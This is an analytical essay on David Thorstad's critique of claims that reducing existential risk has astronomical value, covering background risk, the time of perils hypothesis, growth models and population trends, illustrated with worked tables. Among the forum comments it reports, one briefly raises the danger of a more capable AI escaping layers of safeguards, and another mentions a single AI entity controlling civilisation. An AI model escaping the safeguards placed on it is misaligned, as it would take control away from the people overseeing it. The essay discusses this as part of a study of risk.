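When Thorstad presented the model online in 2022, several readers rejected the assumption that risk stays the same. One argued that extinction requires everybody to die, which should become less likely as humanity grows and spreads. If ten settlements each had an independent 20% chance of destruction in a given century, the chance of losing all ten in that century would be about one in ten million.

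The objection is strongest for local disasters such as asteroid impacts. It is weaker for a hostile AI or an engineered virus that could travel between settlements, because one disaster could then destroy them all. The same reader acknowledged that a larger population could even be more dangerous if one person could kill everybody, though settlements far enough apart might eventually be out of each other's reach.

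The reader also expected richer societies to spend more on survival, and pointed out that engineers routinely make aircraft and computers thousands of times more reliable. Thorstad replied that population growth alone was unlikely to reverse the results, and asked for a worked-out model of how spending makes humanity safer. A constant risk, however low, makes eventual extinction virtually certain. Thorstad said that for humanity to have a real chance of surviving indefinitely, risk would normally have to keep falling exponentially or faster.

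That requirement is slightly too strict. The risks in all future centuries only need to add up to a finite total. If a 20% risk halves every century, humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving forever. If the risk is 20% divided by the square of the century's number (20%, 5%, 2.2% and so on), the chance is about 70%, even though this decline is slower than exponential. But if the risk is 20% divided by the number itself (20%, 10%, 6.7% and so on), the total grows without limit and extinction is virtually certain. Ord has proposed a constitution for humanity that would give each generation a shrinking share of a fixed "risk budget". If every generation kept to its share, the total risk would be finite.

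Such a budget would be hard to enforce. Thorstad notes that if the present generation runs a one in ten risk, a hundred thousand later generations would have to run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million. Each generation would make all the sacrifices its caution required but receive only a small part of the benefit, and nobody alive today could punish later generations for exceeding the budget.

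Another objection is that when the risk is uncertain, putting its average into the model undervalues the future. Suppose there is an even chance that the risk is 20% or 0.2% per century. The average is about 10%, but if humanity survives ten centuries, there is a 90% chance that it was in the safer world all along, and the average falls to about 2%. It falls because survival is evidence that the risk was low. At a constant 10.1%, survival is worth about ten centuries. Under the uncertain risk, it is worth about 250, because the safer world contributes nearly all the value.

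Reducing AI risk isn't necessarily 25 times as valuable, because its value depends on whether AI is dangerous in the same worlds where later centuries are. If AI risk is 20% when later risk is 20%, and 0.2% when later risk is 0.2%, the action is worth fv in both worlds, so the uncertainty doesn't raise its value. The value rises greatly only if AI might be dangerous now in a world that is otherwise safe. In a footnote, Thorstad criticises Millett and Snyder-Beattie for estimating present risk and the length of the future separately when the two are linked. Ord found this point more intriguing than the main argument and wished Thorstad had developed it.

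Ord's model has another limitation that matters especially for AI. *How bad would human extinction be?*, a report that extends the model, notes that the original can't represent periods shorter than a century, such as the few years in which many people expect powerful AI. The original also doesn't consider how long the effects of safety work last. Suppose a safety measure stops a catastrophe this year, but the same danger returns and destroys humanity ten years later. The measure has then gained ten years, a fiftieth of the 500 years that the model would credit to it at a 20% risk.

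### How fast could value grow?

The same reader objected that Thorstad's models of linear and quadratic growth would miss a jump in the value of a century. Humanity uses a tiny fraction of the sun's energy, so the value of a century could eventually be more than a billion times what it is today. It might rise very quickly as people or machines spread through space, then level off when there was nowhere useful left to go.

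Thorstad never considered constant value realistic, and used the growth models to test whether the results hold without it. Thorstad also made rough calculations for value that grows with the fourth and fifth powers of time. At a risk of 20%, removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 1,100 centuries with the fourth power and 24,000 with the fifth. Reaching such large values takes remarkable growth, and a lower estimate of risk would produce them more easily. Thorstad did not examine growth that rises fast and then levels off, and invited readers to work out that case.

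A simple version shows that timing is crucial. Suppose the risk is always 20%, and the value of a century jumps to a billion times its present level after ten centuries. Humanity has about an 11% chance of surviving the ten centuries after this one, so removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 11 million present centuries. That is astronomical, even though the risk stays at 20% in every later century. If the jump comes after 100 centuries, the chance of reaching it is about one in five billion, and the same reduction is worth about an eighth of a century.

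Bentham's Bulldog relies on such a possibility, arguing that even a civilisation sure to destroy itself within 10,000 years might first create immense numbers of happy digital minds. But the second case shows that, on a pessimist's assumptions, 10,000 years is too long to wait for the jump, so it would have to come within the first few thousand years.

The third mistake Thorstad identifies is ignoring population change, and population trends are a reason to doubt that value per century will grow. Global fertility has fallen from more than five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3. If it settles at 1.66, one projection gives only 20 to 30 billion more births in the whole future, even without a catastrophe. Value per century would then shrink. Thorstad accepts that such projections could be wrong and that digital minds might multiply much faster than people. However, anyone who relies on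 digital minds to defend the case for reducing risk may have to care more about the safety of digital populations than of human ones.

Background risk matters even if humanity expands rapidly into space. Thorstad examines a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney in which humanity starts to settle the stars within a thousand years, travelling at a tenth of the speed of light. Tarsney's $1 million project to prevent extinction does more good than global health work only if later risk is below about 1.3% per century. If each settlement needs a thousand years to grow before it sends people to the next star, that limit drops to about 0.15%. Estimates of later risk as high as 20% would exceed both limits.

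### Benefits that background risk doesn't reduce

People alive today will live most of their remaining years in this century, so the risk in later centuries hardly affects how much they would lose in an AI catastrophe. The $10 billion programme saves the same number of them in expectation whether the risk per later century is 20% or 0.02%. *High risk, low reward* accepts that some work on existential risk may be cheap enough that its benefits to people alive today justify it. Ord similarly says that high later risk reduces the benefits of acting now from "overwhelming" to just "large".

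A lower estimate of AI risk reduces the benefits to people alive today, and lower later risk can't offset that loss. If the estimates fall from 10% to 0.1% for AI risk and from 20% to 0.2% for later risk, the programme still saves 50 million lives in expectation, but the number of those lives that belong to people alive today falls from 8.2 million to 82,000.

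## The time of perils: whether risk will fall if humanity survives

High background risk greatly lowers the value of averting an AI catastrophe only if the risk stays high, and many people who give high risk estimates expect it to fall. The time of perils hypothesis is that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level if humanity survives. Anyone who accepts this hypothesis can believe both that the present danger is great and that averting it would, on average, add thousands of centuries of human life.

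The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined the same story on many planets. A species discovers science and soon has the power to destroy itself. Some civilisations limit how that power may be used and survive, while others die out. Derek Parfit proposed the related idea that people today live at the "hinge of history", an especially influential time. His idea is broader, since a period can be influential without being dangerous.

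### A few dangerous centuries, then safety

*High risk, low reward* adds the hypothesis to the simple model of constant risk. Humanity faces a risk r in each of N perilous centuries and a much lower risk in every century after that. Let S be the value of the safe period once humanity reaches it. If the later risk is 0.1% per century, S is 999 centuries of human life. An action that removes a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

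f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S

The term before the plus sign is the benefit during the perilous centuries, which never exceeds f times v, the value of one century. Whether the action has enormous value depends on the term after the plus sign, which is the fall in this century's risk (f × r) multiplied by the chance of surviving the other perilous centuries and by the value of the safe period.

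Thorstad calculates the value, in centuries of human life, of removing a tenth of this century's risk when r is 20%.

| Later risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Without the hypothesis, the same action is worth 0.1 centuries. It is worth 160 times as much if the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1% per century. But if the danger lasts 50 centuries, humanity has only about a one in 70,000 chance of reaching safety, so even a very safe future adds almost nothing to the action's value. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who has the same chance on every day of this year. If both could expect a long life afterwards, the person facing the dangerous weekend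 should do a great deal to survive it. The person facing the dangerous year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

The time of perils hypothesis supports the astronomical value thesis only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Even a fall in risk from 20% to 1% would not be nearly enough.

### What a lower estimate changes

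Thorstad gives figures only for a 20% risk. The table below applies the same formula to risks ten and a hundred times lower, again for an action that removes a tenth of this century's risk. The later risk is 0.1% throughout.

| Perilous centuries (N) | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

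A tenfold lower estimate of r makes the action about eight times less valuable if the danger lasts two centuries, but more than three times as valuable if it lasts twenty centuries. A lower r leaves less risk for the action to remove this century, but it also gives humanity a better chance of surviving the perilous centuries that follow. The second effect grows with the number of those centuries, so it outweighs the first only if the danger lasts long enough.

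The two effects balance when r is close to 1/N, and the action is worth most there. With two perilous centuries, its value peaks at a risk of about 50%, so lowering a risk estimate of 10% or 20% reduces the value. With twenty perilous centuries, the value peaks at a risk of about 5%, where the action is worth 1.9 centuries.

In the simple model, dividing every estimate of existential risk by the same factor leaves the value of an action unchanged. For people who expect a short time of perils, the same division lowers the value, because they already expect later risk to be low. If the critics are right only about AI risk this century, the value falls in proportion to the estimate of that risk, however long the time of perils lasts.

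However, the value falls from a very high level. Suppose this is the only perilous century, later risk is 0.1% per century, and ten billion people live in each century. At an AI risk of 0.1%, a hundredth of Ord's estimate, the hypothetical $10 billion programme that removes 1% of AI risk would save 100 million lives in expectation, at $100 per life. With a later risk of 20% per century, the cost was $20,000 per life. So when AI risk is low, the case for reducing it for the sake of future people depends heavily on whether later centuries will be safe.

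### Wisdom, wealth and other planets

Thorstad first argues that the usual reason for high risk estimates also suggests that risk will rise. People who give these estimates usually say that new technology has given humanity unprecedented power to destroy itself, and future technology will probably be even more powerful. Anyone who expects risk to fall has to explain how humanity will learn to control what it invents.

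Sagan thought humanity had become powerful "without becoming commensurately wise", and would be safer once its wisdom caught up. Ord develops this idea by comparing humanity to a young person who may grow into virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Bostrom mentions a more modest hope that prejudice will decline and people will get used to thinking about global risks.

Thorstad finds these accounts too vague to support a large, rapid fall in risk. Unity is supposed to reduce risk because a world government would care about everyone's safety, whereas a national government cares mainly about its own citizens. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so a world government would protect at most twenty times as many people as their governments do. Even if risk fell by the same factor, from 20% to 1%, Thorstad's table shows that it would still be too high.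 Governments could also become more patient, and some countries have appointed commissioners to speak for future generations, but voters would probably reject a government far more patient than they are.

Wealth offers a more precise argument. Economists have suggested that pollution rises as a poor country industrialises and falls once people are rich enough to care more about clean air than about extra goods. They call this pattern an environmental Kuznets curve. In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, proposed a similar curve for existential risk. The model divides workers between producing consumer goods (C) and producing safety (H), and sets the risk in each period at

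risk = δ × Cᵋ ÷ Hᵝ

Here δ, ε and β are constants. As people get richer, each extra dollar of consumption adds less to their well-being and they have more to lose from a catastrophe, so they move more workers and researchers into safety work. Under a range of assumptions, risk first rises and then falls towards zero fast enough to give humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years. If consumption raises risk much faster than safety work lowers it, a catastrophe may be unavoidable.

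Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis but doubts that consumption causes the main dangers. New technology makes engineered pandemics and hostile AI possible, yet in the model it also helps to produce safety. Adding safety workers may not be enough without new inventions, and such inventions can be dangerous too. For example, a system that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

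The model also assumes that the world chooses its safety spending well. In a comment quoted beneath *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about the paper, Carl Shulman objected that the model treats policy as a single decision by all of humanity weighing consumption against danger. But each country benefits when others pay for safety, so they all tend to spend too little.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) address part of this criticism with a later version of the model, in which risk depends on the level of technology. They find that faster progress usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous stage and becomes willing to pay for safety sooner. They allow for exceptions if policy failures are severe enough, or if the speed of progress itself adds enough danger. The new version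 therefore addresses Thorstad's point about technology better than Shulman's point about policy.

The abstract of the December 2025 version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), adds that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) explains why by distinguishing state risk from transition risk. State risk lasts as long as humanity remains in a dangerous condition, such as having nuclear weapons and no good defence against them. Transition risk comes from making a change, such as running a dangerous experiment for the first time. Ending a dangerous condition sooner reduces state risk, and running an experiment earlier does not change its total danger. But if experimenting twice as fast is more than twice as dangerous, growth can be too fast.

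These results give some reason to expect risk to fall eventually, but they don't show that it will fall within a century or two. Thorstad notes that in the 2020 model, risk may rise for several centuries before it falls. In Thorstad's table, extending the period of high risk from two centuries to ten removes more than four-fifths of the action's value.

Settling other planets might also reduce the risk. Sagan thought every surviving civilisation would have to do it, and Elon Musk has given survival as a reason for colonising Mars. Separate settlements protect best against natural disasters, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at only one in 10,000 over the next century, so removing it would barely change the total risk. Thorstad finds it hard to imagine a few colonists on Mars stopping an AI that could take over the Earth. Settlements around distant stars might be safer, but Thorstad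 expects them to take many millennia.

The philosopher David Mathers is more hopeful. In *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, Mathers (2025) asked other forum users for a reply to Thorstad. In a related discussion, Mathers suggested that risk might fall below one in 100,000 per century once there were about 60 colonies with plans to expand. But Mathers found the question very hard, and sympathised with Thorstad's view that estimates eventually lose credibility if they keep turning out to be badly wrong.

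Even if Mathers's figure is right, the value of reducing risk now depends on when the colonies make humanity safe. At a present risk of 20% per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 270 centuries if safety comes after ten centuries, 29 if it comes after twenty, and only 0.1 if it comes after fifty. At a risk of 2%, removing a tenth is still worth about 74 centuries even if safety takes fifty centuries. Slow routes to safety therefore matter little to people who think present risk is very high, but they can matter a great deal to someone who accepts the critics' lower estimates.

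### AI as the end of the danger

*High risk, low reward* mentions only in a footnote the argument that advanced AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. Thorstad sets this possibility aside because it raises too many questions about AI for one paper. Beneath Riley Harris's summary of the paper, a reader objected that AI is the main reason most people believe the time of perils hypothesis, and that a paper can't refute the hypothesis while leaving out the strongest argument for it. Another reader replied that the paper covers the most popular arguments in the academic literature, and called the claim that a godlike AI will fix everything forever "severely unproven".

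*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) already mentions that safe and powerful AI could automate a wide range of measures against other catastrophes. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum reply to Thorstad, argues that superintelligence is mainly a transition risk, meaning that the danger may not return if humanity survives the arrival of superintelligence or if superintelligence turns out to be impossible. A benign superintelligence with a permanent advantage over every rival might also remove the remaining risks. The reply accepts Thorstad's point that the protection has to be permanent and cover all serious dangers, and says such protection may be unlikely.

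A large but limited reduction in risk would be very good, but it would leave the expected value of the future far from astronomical. A commenter on Harris's summary considered an AI that permanently cuts the risk from 20% to 10% per century. In the simple model, this raises the expected value of the future from four centuries to nine.

Another commenter doubted that a 10% risk could continue for long after humanity reached technological maturity, when its abilities would be close to the greatest feasible. New inventions would no longer surprise it, and it could build defences against every known danger. A high risk would remain only if some threat had no defence, or one too expensive to build. The commenter put the chance that such a threat exists at perhaps 20%. A software engineer in the same discussion was less confident that people could ever make AI share human goals. They might have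 to rely on layers of safeguards instead, and would then face the danger of an AI escaping them in every century that AI remained more capable than people.

Bentham's Bulldog revived the argument in December 2025, arguing that there is a real chance that very advanced AI would almost eliminate the possibility of extinction for billions of years. One reader replied that this makes the case for reducing risk depend on a technology that is dangerous but could also remove every other danger, so the case becomes less attractive to people who don't believe in superintelligence.

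That answer may count the same doubt twice. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible already has a low estimate of AI risk for that reason. The value of safety work depends on what the future is like in the cases where that work prevents an AI catastrophe, and very powerful AI exists in many of those cases.

This defence has two limits. *ARCHES* argues that AI could threaten humanity's existence without reaching human-level general ability, and such a system might be unable to end other dangers. Also, if people only narrowly keep control of one powerful AI, that is a reason to expect trouble with the next. The chance of lasting safety remains a matter of judgement, because none of these replies derives it from a model or from past cases.

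### Four histories of risk

Some defenders think Thorstad asks for too much evidence. When Thorstad presented the model online, one commenter compared four possible histories: risk is not high even now; it has always been high; it was low, is high now and will stay high; or it was low, is high now and will become low again, as the time of perils hypothesis claims.

Thorstad's argument is about people who think that present risk is high. It is very hard to believe that risk was always high, because *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 300,000 years, and at a risk of 20% per century the chance of that is about one in 10²⁹¹. If risk has risen instead, it will either stay high or fall again, as the time of perils hypothesis holds. The commenter saw no reason to think it much more likely to stay high, and wanted strong evidence before giving the time of perils less than a 10% chance.

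A second commenter pointed out that the future is valuable only if the danger is short and very low risk follows, so not every temporary rise in risk would help. There are also many more than four patterns. Risk might rise steadily, move up and down, or make rare jumps and stay at the new level, and all of these could leave it high for a long time. The first commenter admitted overlooking patterns in which risk goes up and down, and then estimated that such general reasoning could show a chance of somewhere between 10% and 0.1%.

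The first commenter also compared humanity with individuals. A person's risk of death can jump after an infection or a gunshot, but it rarely stays at one in four for many periods in a row. Usually the person either dies or their risk returns to roughly its old level, and it almost never falls far below that. For humanity, though, a return to the old level would be enough to make reducing the current risk highly valuable. If the risk fell to Ord's figure for natural causes, 0.01% per century, after two perilous centuries, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth would be worth 160 centuries.

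The first commenter thought that somebody who slept until the 41st century would not expect to wake in a world as dangerous as ours. But anyone who wakes then already knows that humanity has survived, and survival for that long is much more likely if risk fell early. The example therefore shows what survivors should believe about risk, but it doesn't show how likely anyone is to survive.

Another reply draws on economists' estimates of extinction risk. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that this rate gives humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. At a tenth of Stern's rate, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 37%. Someone who finds the two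 rates equally credible should put the chance at about 18%, which is roughly 4,000 times the chance at Stern's rate alone.

The forum post also cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give humanity a very high or very low probability of surviving for a billion years. The post suggests a 5 or 10% chance that something will ensure long-term survival. When a reader asked why the figure shouldn't be 0.5% or 50%, the reply was that it was a subjective judgement, though 0.5% seemed clearly too low. Critics find the same kind of support unconvincing when it is offered for estimates of AI risk.

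### How much a small chance of safety counts

Chappell argues that Thorstad's paper concludes too much from the weakness of these arguments. The paper calls the case for the time of perils inconclusive, but even a 1% chance that the hypothesis is true could give the future a very high expected value. Critics therefore have to show that it is extremely unlikely, not just probably false. Bentham's Bulldog applies the same reasoning to Thorstad's criticism of published calculations. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a state of almost no risk is possible and, if it is, a 10% chance that humanity would reach it after avoiding one particular catastrophe. Preventing that catastrophe is then worth a hundredth of what it would be if safety were certain to follow.

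Whether a 1% chance that risk will fall is enough depends on how far it would fall. If later risk would otherwise be 20% per century, surviving this century gives humanity five more centuries on average. A 1% chance that the risk will be 0.1% instead raises that average to about 15 centuries, and a 1% chance that it will be one in a million raises it to about 10,000.

The next table shows how likely a safe future has to be for the $10 billion programme to save lives as cheaply as malaria nets do, at $5,500 per life. It assumes that ten billion people live in each century, that the safe period would begin after this century, and that later risk is otherwise 20%. It leaves out other dangers this century.

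| AI risk this century | Expected length of future needed | Chance of safety needed, if it means a 0.1% risk per century | Chance of safety needed, if it means one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8 centuries | none | none |
| 0.1% | 18 centuries | 1.3% | 1 in 76,000 |
| 0.01% | 182 centuries | 18% | 1 in 5,700 |

If the risk is a tenth of Ord's estimate, the programme can compete with bed nets even if there is no time of perils. At a hundredth, a small chance of a fairly safe future is enough. At a thousandth, that chance has to be substantial, unless the risk in a safe future would be as low as one in a million. This is the chance of a safe future given that an AI catastrophe has been avoided, which may differ from the overall chance that later centuries will be safe.

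Thorstad argues in *Epistemics (Part 10)* that even 1% may be far too high. The strongest versions of the hypothesis claim that risk is now 10–20% per century, that it will fall within a few centuries, that it will fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 or 100,000, and that it will then stay low, without exception, for a million or a billion years. Each of these four claims needs support, and the combination is less likely than any one of them.

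To show how easy it is to invent a high-stakes possibility, Thorstad proposed the "time of carols", in which everybody in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. Thorstad would give this a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Chappell replied that the time of perils is far more credible. Another participant said one reason is that most people don't want to die and will try to make the world safer, while nobody is trying to bring about the time of carols.

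That is a good reason to treat the two differently, but it doesn't establish a probability of 1%. People have wanted safety throughout history and still built nuclear weapons.

Thorstad's objection is aimed at people who combine high present risk with a very safe future. The critics' lower estimates make a combination of this kind easier to believe. Reaching 0.01% requires a 2,000-fold fall if present risk is 20%, but only a twentyfold fall if it is 0.2%, and at 0.2% nobody has to defend the claim that risk is very high now. The objection has much less force against someone who thinks that risk is fairly low and will stay that way, although on that view there is also less AI risk to remove.

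Relying on a small chance of safety becomes fanatical when the combined probability is small enough. At an AI risk of 0.1%, the $10 billion programme has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If the chance of safety is 1.3%, as in the table, the programme has about a one in 7.5 million chance of bringing about a long, safe future, similar to the chance that a vote in a swing state decides a presidential election. If the chance of safety is one in 76,000, this falls to about one in 7.6 billion, which is far below Lewis's proposed dividing line of one in a million but far above Monton's threshold of one in two quadrillion.

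Thorstad's main worry is that defenders make this move repeatedly. They may assign a small chance to a safe future, another to enormous populations, another to digital minds and another to the moral theory that makes these things count. Suppose the programme's value depends on six independent claims like these, each with a probability of 1%. The combined probability is one in 100 quadrillion, below even Monton's threshold. At Ord's 10% estimate, it would take seven such claims to fall below that threshold. Lowering the AI estimate a hundredfold therefore reduces the combined probability as much as adding one more 1% assumption.

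Safety work that only postpones extinction gains little, even if later centuries would have been very safe. Safety work has astronomical value only if it changes whether humanity reaches the safe period, and estimates of the chance that it will do so have no more evidence behind them than estimates of f.

### Testing the model year by year

*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, which Muñoz Morán wrote for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, extends the model. The extended version measures time in years, so it can represent a law that a new government repeals after five years. It combines four paths of risk with five paths of value, giving 20 scenarios. It also generalises the time of perils to "great filters", dangerous periods of which humanity may face more than one. AI could be one, and a meeting with hostile aliens might be another, later on.

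In a worked example, humanity faces a 20% risk spread over the next 100 years and then 0.01% a year. An action that halves the risk for five years is worth about 28.6 years of the world as it is today.

The main results are for a much weaker action, which removes one ten-thousandth of the risk. The figures below are for an effect that lasts five years, and their unit of value is one year of the world as it is today. Logistic growth is fast growth that eventually reaches a ceiling.

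| Path of risk | Constant value | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth | Logistic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Gradual decline | 0.0005 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |
| Time of perils | 0.0089 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two great filters | 0.0073 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |

If value stays constant, the action is about 18 times as valuable under the time of perils hypothesis as under constant risk, but it is still worth only about three days of the world's present value. If value grows cubically, the action is worth about six million times more than if value stays constant (the report's text gives 11 million, which doesn't match its table). The hypothesis therefore makes small reductions in risk enormously valuable only if the future also becomes much better or much larger than the present.

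A second great filter matters less, lowering the value by a little under a fifth according to the table but about a quarter according to the text. This result depends on the filter being short. In Thorstad's model, where danger can continue for dozens of centuries, additional danger lowers the value far more.

The report also proves that the value of reducing risk is finite in all 20 scenarios. The proof requires that yearly risk never falls all the way to zero and that value doesn't grow exponentially forever. Several readers thought the result depended too much on the first condition. If risk stays at 0.01% a year after the time of perils, humanity has less than one chance in 10⁴³ of surviving another million years, which is far more pessimistic than most believers in the hypothesis are. Muñoz Morán agreed that risk is unlikely to stay constant for so long, and welcomed versions in which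 it continues to fall.

One reader suggested a simple way to model such a fall. Suppose the risk per century is constant but unknown, and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The chance of extinction is then one in two in the first century, one in three in the second if humanity survives the first, one in four in the third, and so on. It falls because each century of survival is evidence that the true risk is low. The chance of surviving n centuries is one in n + 1, which falls so slowly that the expected length of the future is infinite. A reasonable-looking starting assumption can produce the same kind of infinite average as the St Petersburg gamble.

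The benefit of an action also depends heavily on how long its effects last. If value is constant and there is a time of perils, extending the effects from five years to 50 multiplies the benefit by ten. Extending them from 50 to 500 years only slightly more than doubles it, because most of the danger has passed by then. Muñoz Morán doubts that many actions would have effects for more than 50 years, since political and technological change can undo them and somebody else might have done the same thing a little later. A reader suggested two exceptions, safe AI and settlements that can survive without help from Earth. Muñoz Morán accepted that either could reduce risk greatly and for a long time, but thought any single project was unlikely to bring either much closer.
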